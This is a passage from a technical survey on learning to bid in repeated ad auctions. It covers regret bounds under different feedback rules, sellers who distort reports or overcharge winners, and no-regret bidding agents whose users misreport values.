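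Learning is harder when an adversary picks the bidder's values, especially if they fall over time. The bidder then starts with high bids, which reveal little about the low bids it needs later. Han and colleagues prove that the two facts behind the algorithm cannot by themselves guarantee regret better than $T^{2/3}$ in this case. They recover $\sqrt{T}$ with the method from the previous section, which uses high bids to help estimate a low bid's chance of winning.

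This second algorithm bids zero in about the first 21,000 of a million auctions. In each later auction, it checks its candidate bids against successive accuracy targets of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If its estimate for some candidate misses the current target, it makes that bid to learn more. Otherwise it drops the candidates that look clearly worse and moves to the next target. It keeps the observations for each target separate, so the competing bids it sees for one target do not affect which bids it makes for that target. Without this separation, it would choose its samples partly by their results, which could bias the estimates.

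For known values and random competition, minimum-bid feedback cannot improve the $\sqrt{T}$ rate, which is already the limit. But if false reports hide the competing bids from losers, the rate worsens to $T^{2/3}$ again, according to *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026).

### Values that the bidder learns only by winning

An advertiser that sees clicks and sales only after winning has to learn about its value and the competition at the same time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues work out the best possible regret rates for this case, measuring regret against the best fixed bid. Each auction has an item value and a highest competing bid, which may be correlated. These pairs are either drawn independently from one distribution or chosen in advance by an adversary.

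The rates also depend on whether the environment is smooth, meaning that the pairs are not too concentrated. In a $\sigma$-smooth environment, no set of pairs has more than $1/\sigma$ times the probability it would have if all pairs were equally likely. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the chance that the competing bid falls in any range of width 0.01 is at most 10 percent. An adversary in a smooth environment picks a distribution for each auction instead of exact numbers. A floor price that often sets the minimum winning bid would violate the condition, as would competitors who favour round numbers.

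| Feedback | Random, smooth | Random, any distribution | Adversarial, smooth | Adversarial, any sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T$ |
| Minimum-bid | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T$ |
| Winning-bid | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T$ |
| Win/loss | $T^{2/3}$ | $T$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T$ |

In the last three rows of the table, the bidder sees the item's value only if it wins. "Full" feedback also reveals the value after a loss, which a seller could not do by disclosing bids. It serves as a benchmark, and it gives no better rate than minimum-bid feedback.

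When a bidder knows its values and faces random competition, announcing the winning bid is enough for $\sqrt{T}$ regret. If it doesn't know its values, it also needs to learn, after each win, the lowest bid that would have won. Announcing only the winning bid improves on win/loss feedback in just one column of the table.

### How a good bid can stay hidden

In that column, a bidder with win/loss feedback may never learn to bid well. Suppose that half the items are worth 1 and face a competing bid of 0.4, while the other half are worth nothing and face a competing bid a tiny amount above 0.4. The bidder wins ties in this model, so a bid of exactly 0.4 wins all the valuable items and none of the worthless ones, and earns 0.3 per auction on average. Any lower bid wins nothing. A bid above both competing bids wins every item but earns less than 0.1 on average, because the average item is worth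 only 0.5.

A bidder that does not know the number 0.4 can search for it. A loss means its bid was too low, and a win with a worthless item means it was too high, so it can halve the remaining range each time. But the gap between the two competing bids can be too narrow for any search to hit in $T$ auctions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues place the good bid at random between 1/3 and 1/2, make the gap smaller than $3^{-2T}$, and prove that every algorithm then has a regret of at least $T/13$, or about 77,000 in a million auctions. If the seller announced winning bids, the bidder could bid zero a few times, see both competing bids and try each.

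This trap arises only when the bidder doesn't know an item's value. A bidder that knows the value can safely round its bid up a little, because any extra items it wins are worth nearly as much to it as those it would have won anyway, whereas the extra items here are all worthless.

The trap also works only if bids can be arbitrarily precise. If bids must be whole cents between 0 and 1, the bidder can try all of them, and its regret against the best whole-cent bid is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, where $K$, the number of possible bids, is about 100. The worst entry in the win/loss row is therefore a poor guide to regret in a market with a coarse price grid.

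The same is true of the last column, where even full feedback does not help. The adversary keeps a range that starts as 1/2 to 2/3. Before each auction it cuts the range to a third of its width, keeping either the top or the bottom third at random. It then offers either an item worth 1 with a competing bid at the lower end of the range, or a worthless item with a competing bid at the upper end. Some bid lies inside every range, so it wins all the items worth 1, avoids all the worthless ones and earns at least 1/6 per auction. The bidder can see the past ranges but not which third comes next, so it earns at most 1/8 per auction and its regret is at least $T/24$. After three auctions, however, the range is less than a cent wide.

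### Why the winning bid is not enough

The $T^{2/3}$ rate for winning-bid feedback arises because the bidder sees the value only after a win and the competing bid only after a loss. It never sees both for the same item, so it cannot directly observe how they are related. Unlike the previous cause, this one does not depend on extreme precision.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues construct a market in which every bid between 0.25 and 0.75 has the same expected payoff, except for bids in one narrow range, which earn slightly more. High-value items are more common than usual when the competing bid falls in the lower half of that range, and less common when it falls in the upper half. A bid above the range wins items from both halves, so the two differences cancel out. A bid below the range loses the items from both halves, and the competing bids look the same as they would without the differences.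 The bidder can therefore detect the differences only by bidding inside the range.

Ignoring constants, the range of better bids could be in any of about 100 places when there are a million auctions, and a bid in the wrong place loses about 1/100. Checking one place takes about $100^2$ auctions, so checking them all loses about $100 \times 100^2 \times 1/100 = 10{,}000$. An agent that doesn't check also loses about 10,000, because it misses the better bids in all million auctions.

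An algorithm called Collecting Bandit matches this rate when the pairs are random draws. It bids zero in the first $T^{2/3}$ auctions, which reveals the competing bids. It then picks about 100 candidate bids from these, spaced so that few competing bids fall between neighbours, and runs a bandit algorithm on them. Spacing the candidates by where competing bids fall, instead of evenly, keeps the bidder from missing a narrow range of profitable bids.

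With minimum-bid feedback, a winner sees both the value and the competing bid, and can work out what every possible bid would have earned. A loser knows only that bids below the competing bid would have earned nothing. High bids are therefore more informative than low ones, whereas low bids are more informative when values are known and feedback is the winning bid.

Exp3.FPA, a version of EXP3 by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, uses this. After a win, it updates its payoff estimate for every bid that would have won, dividing each payoff by the total probability of making a winning bid. This makes its estimates less noisy than those of EXP3. It also occasionally makes its highest bid so that it keeps seeing values. With 1,000 possible bids and a million auctions, it does this about twice in every thousand auctions, and its regret against the best of those bids is at most about 6,900, compared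 with 56,000 for EXP3 with only 100 bids.

The other constants are much looser. For random draws from any distribution, the proven upper bound after a million auctions is about 250,000 with minimum-bid feedback, while the proven lower bound with winning-bid feedback is 3. These bounds alone do not show that the extra disclosure helps within a million auctions, though the mechanism suggests it would.

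### Unknown values in second-price auctions

A second-price bidder has less to learn, because its best bid is its expected value for the item, whatever the others bid. But it may underestimate that value early on, bid too low, rarely win, and so get little evidence to correct the mistake. The algorithm of Jonathan Weed, Vianney Perchet and Philippe Rigollet (2016) therefore deliberately bids above its estimate, by an amount that shrinks as the bidder wins more items.

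Bidding too high costs little in this format. If the bidder bids 0.01 above its value, it loses money from the excess only when the competing bid falls between its value and its bid, and then it loses at most 0.01. If competing bids are spread out, the expected loss is therefore of order $0.01^2$. Achddou, Cappé and Garivier (2021), in *Fast Rate Learning in Stochastic First Price Bidding*, report that the regret of this algorithm grows only like $\log^2 T$ for random values, under mild assumptions on the competing bids. For a million auctions, $\log^2 T$ is about 190. For adversarial values, Weed and colleagues have algorithms whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

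Zhe Feng, Chara Podimata and Vasilis Syrgkanis (2018) developed a more general method for auctions in which bidders see their values only after winning. In a first-price auction, it needs minimum-bid feedback. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give its regret bound as being of order

$$\sqrt{T \ln \max(1/\Delta_0,\, T)},$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the smallest gap between competing bids. If different bids are always at least a cent apart, this is about 3,700 for a million auctions. In the adversary's shrinking ranges, the gap falls to about $3^{-T}$, its logarithm is proportional to $T$, and the bound becomes useless. Achddou and colleagues add that the bidder has to know the smallest gap in advance, which is easy if the auction has a fixed price step.

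### Learning faster under stronger assumptions

The rates so far are for the worst case, and ordinary markets may be easier. Achddou and colleagues study a first-price bidder with an unknown value and minimum-bid feedback, assuming that values and competing bids are random and independent. If the distribution of competing bids is also regular enough, there is a single best bid, and expected payoff falls slowly on either side of it. An error of 0.01 in the bid then reduces expected payoff by about 0.0001. Their algorithm achieves a rate of $T^{1/3+\epsilon}$ for any $\epsilon > 0$, where $T^{1/3}$ is 100 for a million auctions. Without the regularity, it still achieves about $\sqrt{T}$. Learning is difficult when two quite different bids are almost equally good, because a small estimation error can lead to a very different bid.

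Stronger assumptions can also make up for poor disclosure. *Joint Value Estimation and Bidding in Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) derives a bound under win/loss feedback whose main term grows like $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$. The improvement holds only if the bound's other terms, for a starting phase and for errors, stay small.

*Learning to Bid in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Dynamic Values* (Heymann and Sakhi, 2026) studies auctions in which an item's value depends on how long ago the bidder last won. For example, showing someone the same ad twice in quick succession may be wasteful. Bidding the current value is then no longer best, because winning now changes the value of later items. The bidder receives only aggregated feedback at the end of a period. Even so, regret grows only logarithmically if the functions that describe the market are piecewise linear, and at a cube-root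 rate if they are smooth.

### Competitors who respond

None of these theorems covers competitors who learn from the bidder's behaviour and respond to it. In the random models, the distribution of competing bids never changes. In the other models, an adversary picks the sequence of competing bids, or their distributions, before the first auction, so it cannot react to the bidder.

Achddou and colleagues defend the assumption for online advertising by arguing that many advertisers rarely or never change their bids and that each bidder takes part in only a fraction of the auctions.

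Collecting Bandit could gather misleading data if competitors do respond to its bids. It bids zero in the first 10,000 of a million auctions to find out what others bid. Because it bids zero, competitors who are also learning would discover that they can win with lower bids. Its sample would then contain unusually low competing bids, which could rise again once it started trying to win.

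## When the reports to losing bidders are distorted

The seller can also give bidders misleading data. In a first-price auction, the seller cannot secretly overcharge the winner, who knows its own bid, but a loser usually cannot check what the seller tells it about the competition. A false report after one auction could change what the loser bids in the next.

Foscari, Tullii and Perchet, in *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer*, model distorted reports using a first-price auction with an artificial bid. Only the real bids determine who wins and what the winner pays. The seller shows a losing bidder the larger of the highest competing bid and the artificial one. For example, a bidder who loses to 0.5 sees 0.5 if the artificial bid is 0.2, but 0.8 if the artificial bid is 0.8. A winner sees no competing bid, as under winning-bid feedback. Foscari et al. cite eBay's ban on shilling, the use of fake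 bids to push up prices, but do not claim that any advertising exchange distorts its reports in this way.

### Why a trusting learner bids too high

As before, let $G(b)$ be the probability that the highest competing bid is at or below $b$. Let $H(b)$ be the same probability for the artificial bid, which is independent of the real ones. The report is the larger of these two bids, so it is at or below $b$ only if both are, which has probability $G(b) \times H(b)$. This is never more than $G(b)$, so the competition looks stronger than it is.

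Suppose a bidder collects reports while bidding zero, takes them for real competing bids, and then picks the bid with the highest expected payoff. With honest reports, it would maximize $(v - b) \times G(b)$. At the best bid, the gain in wins from bidding slightly more equals the added cost:

$$v - b = \frac{1}{r_G(b)}, \qquad r_G(b) = \frac{g(b)}{G(b)}.$$

Here $g$ is the density of the highest competing bid, which is the rate at which $G$ rises. The ratio $r_G$, called the reverse hazard rate, measures how fast the chance of winning grows relative to its current level. If it is 2, raising the bid by 0.01 makes a win about 2 percent more likely. The higher this rate, the less the bidder should shade its bid.

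The trusting bidder uses $G \times H$ in place of $G$. The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so the bidder's estimate of the rate is

$$r_G(b) + r_H(b).$$

Since $r_H$ cannot be negative, the bidder shades too little.

For example, suppose the bidder's value is 0.9 and the real and artificial bids are both uniform between 0 and 1. Both rates are then $1/b$. The right bid solves $0.9 - b = b$, which gives 0.45. The trusting bidder solves $0.9 - b = b/2$ and bids 0.60.

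| | Bid of 0.45 | Bid of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning according to the reports | 0.2025 | 0.36 |
| Expected payoff according to the reports | 0.091 | 0.108 |
| Real chance of winning | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Real expected payoff | 0.2025 | 0.18 |

The mistake reduces the bidder's payoff by 11 percent. If the competing bids stay the same, it raises the seller's average revenue from about 0.60 to 0.68 per auction.

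A bidder would bid about 0.52 if half of its data were distorted. Foscari and colleagues prove that the highest bid that looks optimal never falls as the share of distorted reports grows, though it may stay the same. For example, if the artificial bid is 0 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, every bid between 0 and 1 appears to win a tenth as often as it really does, so 0.45 still looks best.

The upward bias also depends on how the bidder uses its data, and the distortion can instead hide the gain from bidding more. Suppose the bidder starts by bidding 0.2 and counts its own wins, which are 20 percent of auctions. In another 11 percent, it loses and sees a report of at most 0.45. It would conclude that a bid of 0.45 wins 31 percent of the time, when the true rate is 45 percent. It would therefore expect that bid to earn 0.141 on average, barely more than the 0.14 it already earns.

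### Correcting the reports

A bidder that knows $H$ can correct for the artificial bids. Suppose it bids 0.3 and wants to know how often 0.6 would win. A bid of 0.6 wins whenever 0.3 does, and also when the highest competing bid falls between the two. In the second case, the bidder sees a report of 0.6 or less only if the artificial bid is also that low, which has probability $H(0.6)$. Dividing the number of such reports by $H(0.6)$ corrects for the cases that the artificial bids hid.

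With the uniform distributions above, a bidder that bids 0.3 in 1,000 auctions should expect to win 300 and to see a report of 0.6 or less in 180 of its losses. It then estimates that bidding 0.6 would have won 300 + 180/0.6 = 600 auctions, which is correct.

The correction works only for bids at or above the one the bidder made. For a bid of 0.2, the formula would count all 300 wins, although 0.2 would have won only 200 of those auctions. The correction also adds noise, for the same reason EXP3 does. If the artificial bid is 0.6 or less only one time in a hundred, each report that gets through counts as a hundred.

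The algorithm therefore uses the corrected reports only in alternate auctions. In the others, as a fallback, it ignores the reports, tries the bids still under consideration in turn, and records only how often each one wins. False reports cannot affect these records, because the real bids decide who wins. The first method to estimate the payoffs accurately enough determines which bids to drop. The bidder then starts again with a finer grid of bids and an accuracy target twice as strict.

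### How much the distortion slows learning

The rate depends on $\gamma$, a lower limit on $H$ over the bids still under consideration. It measures how often the artificial bid is low enough to leave the real one visible. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

$$\min\{T^{2/3},\; \sqrt{T}\,\gamma^{-1/4}\}.$$

| $\gamma$ | Regret after a million auctions, without constants |
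|---|---|
| 1 (honest reports) | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 3,200 |
| 0.0001 or less | 10,000 |

Regret roughly triples when only one artificial bid in a hundred is low enough. The bidder still learns at a faster rate than with win/loss feedback until $\gamma$ falls to $T^{-2/3}$, or one in 10,000 here.

No algorithm can have a better rate in general. To prove this, Foscari and colleagues construct a market in which all bids in some range earn the same, except that bids in a hidden band earn slightly more. If the band is wide, the bidder can easily find it by trying different bids. If it is narrow, the frequency of competing bids has to change sharply there, which shows up in the reports. The band is hardest to find when its width is about $\sqrt{\gamma}$. For $\gamma = 0.01$ and a million auctions, it is about 0.1 wide and its bids earn about 0.003 more than the others. This difference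 is too small for the bidder to find the band reliably, and missing it in most auctions reduces its total earnings by about 3,200. Knowing $H$ does not help, because the bidder can tell from it how often the reports are informative but not where the band is.

These bounds assume that values, real competing bids and artificial bids are independent draws from fixed distributions. The distribution of real competing bids must also be continuous, and $b + 1/r_G(b)$ must never fall as $b$ rises. Expected payoff then rises to one peak or plateau and declines after it, so the nearly best bids for each value form an interval. The faster rate also requires that $H$ does not jump sharply among the bids under consideration. If $H$ does jump sharply there, the algorithm relies on its fallback.

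The upper and lower bounds match only if the bids under consideration for all values lie in one connected range. If they lie in $\rho$ separate ranges, the upper bound for the faster rate grows by a factor of $\rho^{1/4}$. It is not known whether this factor is necessary.

### If the bidder does not know the distribution

A seller that distorts its reports is unlikely to publish the distribution of its artificial bids. The fallback works without this distribution, so the bidder can still achieve $T^{2/3}$. But correcting the reports with a wrong guess of the distribution can badly mislead the bidder. In the example, it would estimate 500 wins for a bid of 0.6 if it believed $H(0.6)$ was 0.9, and 900 wins if it believed $H(0.6)$ was 0.3.

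The bidder could try to measure $H$ by sometimes bidding 0.6. It would find that this bid wins about 600 auctions in 1,000, or 300 more than a bid of 0.3. With accurate reports, it would have seen the competing bids in all 300 of those auctions when bidding 0.3. It saw only 180, which would show that the reports are distorted and that $H(0.6)$ must be about 180/300 = 0.6.

This test relies on the slow win/loss experiments that the reports were supposed to replace. Foscari and colleagues leave open what rate is possible when $H$ is unknown. They also note that a seller could make the distortion depend on the learner's bid or on past auctions. Measurements from one bid might then be wrong for another.

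### Modelled competition in Google's feedback

Google openly sends bidders modelled data about one kind of competition. In many mobile apps, a bidder can win Google's auction and still not show its ad, because it must then compete with other ad networks in the publisher's mediation chain. Google's *Win and loss notifications* explains that the chain ranks networks by the price they are expected to pay and gives the space to the first one that returns a winning bid.

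The modelled data are the random samples mentioned earlier, which represent this outside competition. According to *Improved yield through shared mediation information*, a help page for Google's AdMob service, a model generates them from the networks' prices and how often each fills the space. Google says it uses the samples to make bidders more competitive and so increase publishers' income.

That purpose benefits the seller's side, but it does not make the practice deceptive, because a bidder can always tell the modelled sample from the auction result. Google's *OpenRTB Integration*, a technical guide for bidders, lists the sample in its own labelled field, separate from the minimum bid to win, and suggests using the two together to train bidding models. The sample is zero if there was no mediation chain.

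Bidders also face real competition from outside the auction. When a network in the chain beats a bidder, Google can report that network's estimated price. To show its ad, the bidder would have had to bid the larger of this price and the auction's minimum. Foscari and colleagues' seller also reports the larger of two numbers, but the right response to that report is different. Suppose the highest competing bid in the auction and the best outside price are independent and both uniform between 0 and 1. A bid of $b$ then wins the ad space with probability $b^2$, and a bidder with a value of 0.9 should bid 0.60. A bidder that ignored the outside networks would bid only 0.45.

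Bidders who rely on the model's samples may overbid if the samples are too high, or lose space they could have won at a profit if they are too low. Google's description of the field gives no measure of the model's accuracy. The Media Rating Council's *Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026) would require auctioneers to disclose the error in estimates and models involved in their auctions, but auctioneers choose whether to submit to the Council's audits.

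### Sellers who overcharge the winner

In a second-price auction, a seller can cheat more directly by overstating the second-highest bid and charging the winner too much. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Learning against Non-credible Auctions*, study a bidder who faces such a seller repeatedly. If the bidder wins with a bid of $b$ against a highest competing bid of $m$, it pays

$$p = \alpha m + (1 - \alpha) b.$$

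The seller is honest if $\alpha = 1$ and secretly runs a first-price auction if $\alpha = 0$. With $\alpha = 0.75$, a winner that bid 0.8 pays 0.5 when the second-highest bid is 0.4. On average, this is the same as charging the winner its full bid in a quarter of auctions and the second-highest bid in the rest.

Bidding one's value is no longer best, because a higher bid now raises the price. The best bid satisfies $v - b = (1 - \alpha)/r_G(b)$, so the bidder should shade its bid more when the seller is less honest. With a value of 0.9, uniform competing bids and $\alpha = 0.5$, the best bid is 0.60 and earns 0.27 on average, while bidding 0.9 earns 0.2025. A learner that discovers the overcharging will lower its bids.

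If $\alpha$ is above zero and the bidder knows it, the bidder can work out the competing bid from the price whenever it wins. In the example, the competing bid is (0.5 − 0.25 × 0.8)/0.75 = 0.4. If $\alpha = 0$, the price is the bidder's own bid and reveals nothing. This explains the difference between the first two rows of the table. The table omits logarithmic factors except in the third row.

| What the bidder knows in advance | What it sees | Regret grows like |
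|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$, which is between 0 and 1 | its wins and payments | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| that $\alpha = 0$ | its wins and payments | $T^{2/3}$ |
| only the distribution of competing bids | its wins and payments | at most $\log^2 T$ |
| neither | its wins and payments | $T^{2/3}$ |
| neither | a price after every auction, won or lost | $\sqrt{T}$ |

In the third row, the bidder calculates what it should have earned so far for each possible $\alpha$ and picks the value that best fits its actual earnings. The rates in the third and last rows depend on smoothness conditions on the competing bids.

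The last row also requires $\alpha$ to stay above some known positive minimum. In this setting, the seller uses the same formula to give losers a false minimum winning bid. This number is too low because a loser's bid is below the highest competing bid. A bidder who loses with 0.5 against 0.7 sees 0.6 if $\alpha = 0.5$, and may think a small increase would have been enough. So a seller hoping for higher bids might understate the competition to losers, as here, or overstate it, as in Foscari and colleagues' model.

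In a laboratory experiment by Dianat and Freer (2021), *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, participants played the seller and kept the revenue. In one version of the second-price auction, the seller could break the rules. According to Wang and colleagues, the sellers often overcharged but typically did not charge the winner its full bid. This fits an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, though a real platform would also have to consider its reputation. The theory assumes that $\alpha$ never changes, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether a bidder could still learn if the seller varied it over time.

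## Second-price auctions between no-regret bidders

The regret bounds in the previous sections assume that competitors do not respond to the bidder, but two learning agents do respond to each other. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that two multiplicative-weights agents with different fixed values do not both learn to bid truthfully in repeated second-price auctions, even though bidding one's value is best whatever the rival does. The agent with the higher value soon wins every auction, as it would if both bid truthfully. The other agent keeps bidding below its value, so the average price stays below the second-highest value.

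In the limit, the high agent bids every amount between the low agent's value and its own equally often, while the low agent bids every amount from zero to its value with positive probability.

### Why the losing agent stops learning

Suppose two agents have values of 1 and 0.5 and bid in whole cents. After each auction, both learn what every possible bid would have earned them.

1. The low agent can make 51 different bids, from 0 to 0.50. A bid of 0.50 never earns less than any of the others, so its probability never falls below the initial 1/51, or about 2 percent.
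2. The high agent therefore faces a bid of 0.50 in at least 2 percent of auctions. Any lower bid then loses, while any higher bid wins and earns 0.5. The high agent's weights shift towards bids above 0.50, and its probability of bidding 0.50 or less shrinks geometrically. The expected number of auctions in which it bids that low is therefore limited, however long the run.
3. Once the high agent bids above 0.50, the low agent has nothing to learn. If the high agent bids 0.80, for example, then 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 would all have lost and earned zero. Multiplicative weights leaves all the low agent's weights as they were.

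So the low agent learns only from the early auctions in which the high agent bids too low. A lower learning rate makes this period longer, but it also makes the low agent learn less from each auction, and the two effects cancel out. For example, suppose both agents have a learning rate of 0.002, and a bid of 0.50 would have earned the low agent 250 more than a bid of zero over the whole period. Hedge then gives 0.50 $e^{0.002 \times 250} \approx 1.6$ times the weight of zero. With a learning rate of 0.001, the period would be about twice as long and the difference about 500, so the ratio would be the same.

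The early auctions shift the low agent's bids upwards. Whenever a low bid would have won, a higher bid would have won at the same price, so higher bids get at least as much weight. The high agent's bids above 0.50 all win at the same price, so their weights stay equal.

Better disclosure cannot solve this problem, because the agents in the theorem already know the payoff of every bid they could have made. In the long run, every bid up to the low agent's value would earn it zero, so it has no regret. A programmer who knew the auction format could make the agent bid its value, but this would not raise its user's payoff, because the seller bears the whole loss.

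The prediction about who wins holds for more algorithms than the prediction about the price. Kolumbus and Nisan show that if two mean-based no-regret agents settle into a stable distribution of bids, the high agent always wins. Bidding just above the low agent's value always earns the high agent at least as much as a bid that sometimes loses, and sometimes earns it more. A mean-based agent eventually abandons the worse bid. The low agent's losing bids all earn the same, so this argument doesn't rule out any of them.

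### How low the price stays

Kolumbus and Nisan simulated auctions between agents with values of 1 and 0.5, using several algorithms. The second-price outcome would be a price of 0.5.

| Algorithm used by both agents | Average price over 50,000 auctions |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 0.271 ± 0.003 |
| Hedge | 0.270 ± 0.005 |
| Follow the perturbed leader | 0.26 ± 0.11 |
| Follow the perturbed leader, with more weight on recent auctions | 0.256 ± 0.017 |

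If the low agent made every bid from 0 to 0.5 equally often, the average price would be 0.25, so what it learned early on raised the price by only about 0.02, to 0.27. Results for follow-the-perturbed-leader vary much more from run to run. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, report no systematic deviation from equilibrium in their own simulations, but a price of 0.27 is also consistent with equilibrium.

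The same pattern appeared in a simulated generalized second-price auction, similar to those that search engines use, for two ad slots on one page. The highest bidder gets the best slot, the next bidder gets the next slot, and each pays the next-highest bid for every click. The lower slot attracted half as many clicks as the top one, and the values per click were again 1 and 0.5. Both agents sometimes bid around 0.4, but their bids moved together, so the agent with the higher value still nearly always got the top slot.

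Kolumbus and Nisan ask whether search engines lose revenue in this way. They expect a smaller loss in practice, because many advertisers compete and their values change from auction to auction, but they say it is far from clear that the loss is small.

### Reporting a false value to one's own agent

A low price gives users a reason to mislead their own agents. Suppose a user with a value of 0.4 faces a rival with a value of 0.5. If both report truthfully, the first user's agent almost always loses and earns nothing. If the first user reports a value of 1 instead, its agent becomes the high agent and wins almost every auction. The average price is about 0.27, so the user earns about 0.13 per auction. The rival earns nothing, although it values the item more.

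Against a truthful rival, the user would pay 0.5 and lose money. The false report works because the rival's agent is still learning and stops before it reaches 0.5.

In the simulations, the user's payoff became positive once the user reported a value far enough above 0.5, and the payoff kept rising with higher reports. An agent with a reported value of 10 can bid anything from 0 to 10, so at the start only about 5 percent of its bids are below 0.5. The rival's agent therefore learns very little, its bids stay almost evenly spread between 0 and 0.5, and the average price approaches 0.25.

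Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, treat this as a game between the users. Each user reports a number to its agent, the agents play many rounds, and each user receives the average payoff calculated from its true value. The game is manipulation-free if truthful reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium. No-regret agents do not guarantee this, because regret is calculated with the rivals' past behaviour held fixed. A user can consider how its report will change that behaviour, but the agent does not try to influence how other agents learn.

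The same problem arises outside auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan give the example of two firms whose agents choose how much to produce. Each unit costs 1/2, and the market price is 1 minus total output. If both firms report their costs truthfully, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that its cost is 3/8, the agent produces 1/4, the rival's agent cuts its output to 1/8 in response, and the first firm earns 1/32. When both firms misreport optimally, each reports a cost of 2/5 and earns 1/50, less than if both had been truthful.

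### Equilibria between the users

In the second-price auction, misreporting can lead to many outcomes. When one user reports a very high value, the price is about half the other user's report. So the first user gains from reporting as high a value as possible, as long as the other's report is below a limit somewhat less than twice the first user's true value. The other user loses whatever it reports, so any losing report is equally good for it.

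With true values of 0.4 and 0.5, either user can win every auction. The user with a value of 0.4 might report the highest number its agent accepts, while its rival reports anything from zero to somewhat less than 0.8. If the roles are reversed, the upper limit on the losing user's report is somewhat less than 1. If both users report 10, the winner pays far more than the item is worth to either of them.

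In equilibrium, only the losing user can report truthfully. The seller earns about 0.05 per auction if the losing user reports 0.1, and about 0.35 if the report is 0.7. Kolumbus and Nisan see no natural way to predict which equilibrium users would choose, so they don't predict revenue. In first-price auctions, however, they find that users do best to report truthfully, as the next section explains.

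The seller can earn even less if the agents can pay each other, as Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) show in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*. Suppose the values are 1 and 0.5, and the high agent pays the low agent 0.01 whenever the low agent bids zero. Bidding zero now earns the low agent more than its other losing bids, which all earn nothing, so it learns to bid zero. The high agent then wins the item at a total cost of 0.01, and the seller gets nothing.

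The low agent's user might try to pay the high agent to lose. To prevent this, the high agent's user also instructs its agent to pay the rival a large sum whenever that agent bids anything but its own value. The high agent then learns to bid its value, and no payment the rival could afford would change that. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that these arrangements form an approximate equilibrium for any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ. The equilibrium requires a way to transfer money between agents and a user willing to commit to the large payment.

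### Random bids at the start and changing values

An earlier result is more favourable to the second-price auction. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues) proves that mean-based agents learn to bid truthfully under two conditions that the previous model lacks. Each bidder draws a new value before every auction, and all the agents first bid completely at random for a long phase. After that phase, each agent bids its value with high probability in every auction, which is a stronger result than one about play averaged over time.

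The random phase gives truthful bidding a lead. With a value of 0.5, a bid of 0.5 earns more than a bid of 0.3 whenever the highest competing bid is 0.4. That lead is preserved because the rivals' values vary, so the highest competing bid will sometimes be 0.4 even if all the rivals bid truthfully. Feng and colleagues divide the run into increasingly long blocks and show that the lead built up in each block is enough to keep the agents truthful in the next.

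A long enough random phase should also work when values persist. Suppose the high agent has a value of 1 and bids at random between 0 and 1, while the low agent has a value of 0.5. The low agent earns about 0.031 more per auction by bidding 0.50 than by bidding 0.25. Over 100,000 random auctions, this difference adds up to about 3,100, so Hedge with a learning rate of 0.002 gives 0.25 about 1/500 of the weight it gives 0.50. After 1,000 random auctions, the two weights would differ by only 6 percent.

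Changing values help only if they sometimes change who wins. If one advertiser's values vary between 0.8 and 1 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.6, the second will still lose every auction once the first has learned to bid high enough. Feng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the highest value among a bidder's rivals takes every possible level with at least some minimum probability. Aggarwal and colleagues likewise conclude that the main question is whether the bidders' ranking stays the same.

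The theorem's random phase is also very long. For two bidders with values drawn uniformly from ten levels, its conditions require about 890,000 random auctions, and the error term falls below 1 percent only after about 7.7 million. Agents in the experiments by Feng and colleagues learned much faster than the theory predicts. They usually made the bid with the best record and occasionally tried a random one. Agents that used a neural network to choose among 100 bid levels also learned to bid truthfully.

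The result extends to auctions of several ad slots under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules, which charge each winner for the loss it causes the other bidders. Truthful bidding is always optimal under these rules, unlike in the generalized second-price auction.

Feng and colleagues also study first-price auctions with two bidders whose values are uniform over evenly spaced levels up to 1. They prove that after the random phase, each agent learns to bid half its value, rounded up by at most one price step. This is the standard equilibrium when each bidder knows only the distribution of the other's value. The proof is harder than for second-price auctions because bidding half one's value is not the best response to every possible rival. With a fine price grid, the average price is about 1/3 in both formats. In the first-price auction the winner pays about half the higher value, which averages 2/3,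 and in the second-price auction the winner pays about the lower value, which averages 1/3.

### When the loser learns faster

With persistent values and no random phase, the low agent can still learn to bid truthfully if its learning rate is high enough relative to its rival's. Kolumbus and Nisan's proof implicitly gives both agents the same rate, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues let the rates differ.

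In the earlier example, before the high agent stopped bidding low, a bid of 0.50 would have earned the low agent 250 more than a bid of zero. With a learning rate of 0.02 instead of 0.002, the low agent would learn much more from the same few auctions. If the high agent behaved as before, the weight of 0.50 would be $e^5$, or about 150, times the weight of zero.

Aggarwal and colleagues prove that the loser learns to bid truthfully if the ratio of its learning rate to the winner's grows without limit as the number of auctions $T$ increases. For example, the loser's rate might be $T^{-1/3}$ and the winner's $T^{-1/2}$, which are 0.01 and 0.001 for a million auctions. If the ratio stays bounded, the loser's average bid remains below its value. The usual tuning for low regret makes both rates proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the ratio stays bounded and the loser does not learn to bid truthfully.

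Users also have little reason to create the right difference in learning rates. The losing user earns nothing either way. The winning user benefits if its agent learns fast, because the rival's agent then has fewer chances to learn to bid higher. Aggarwal and colleagues note that if both users choose their learning rates before drawing their values from the same distribution, the loser will fail to learn truthful bidding at least half the time.

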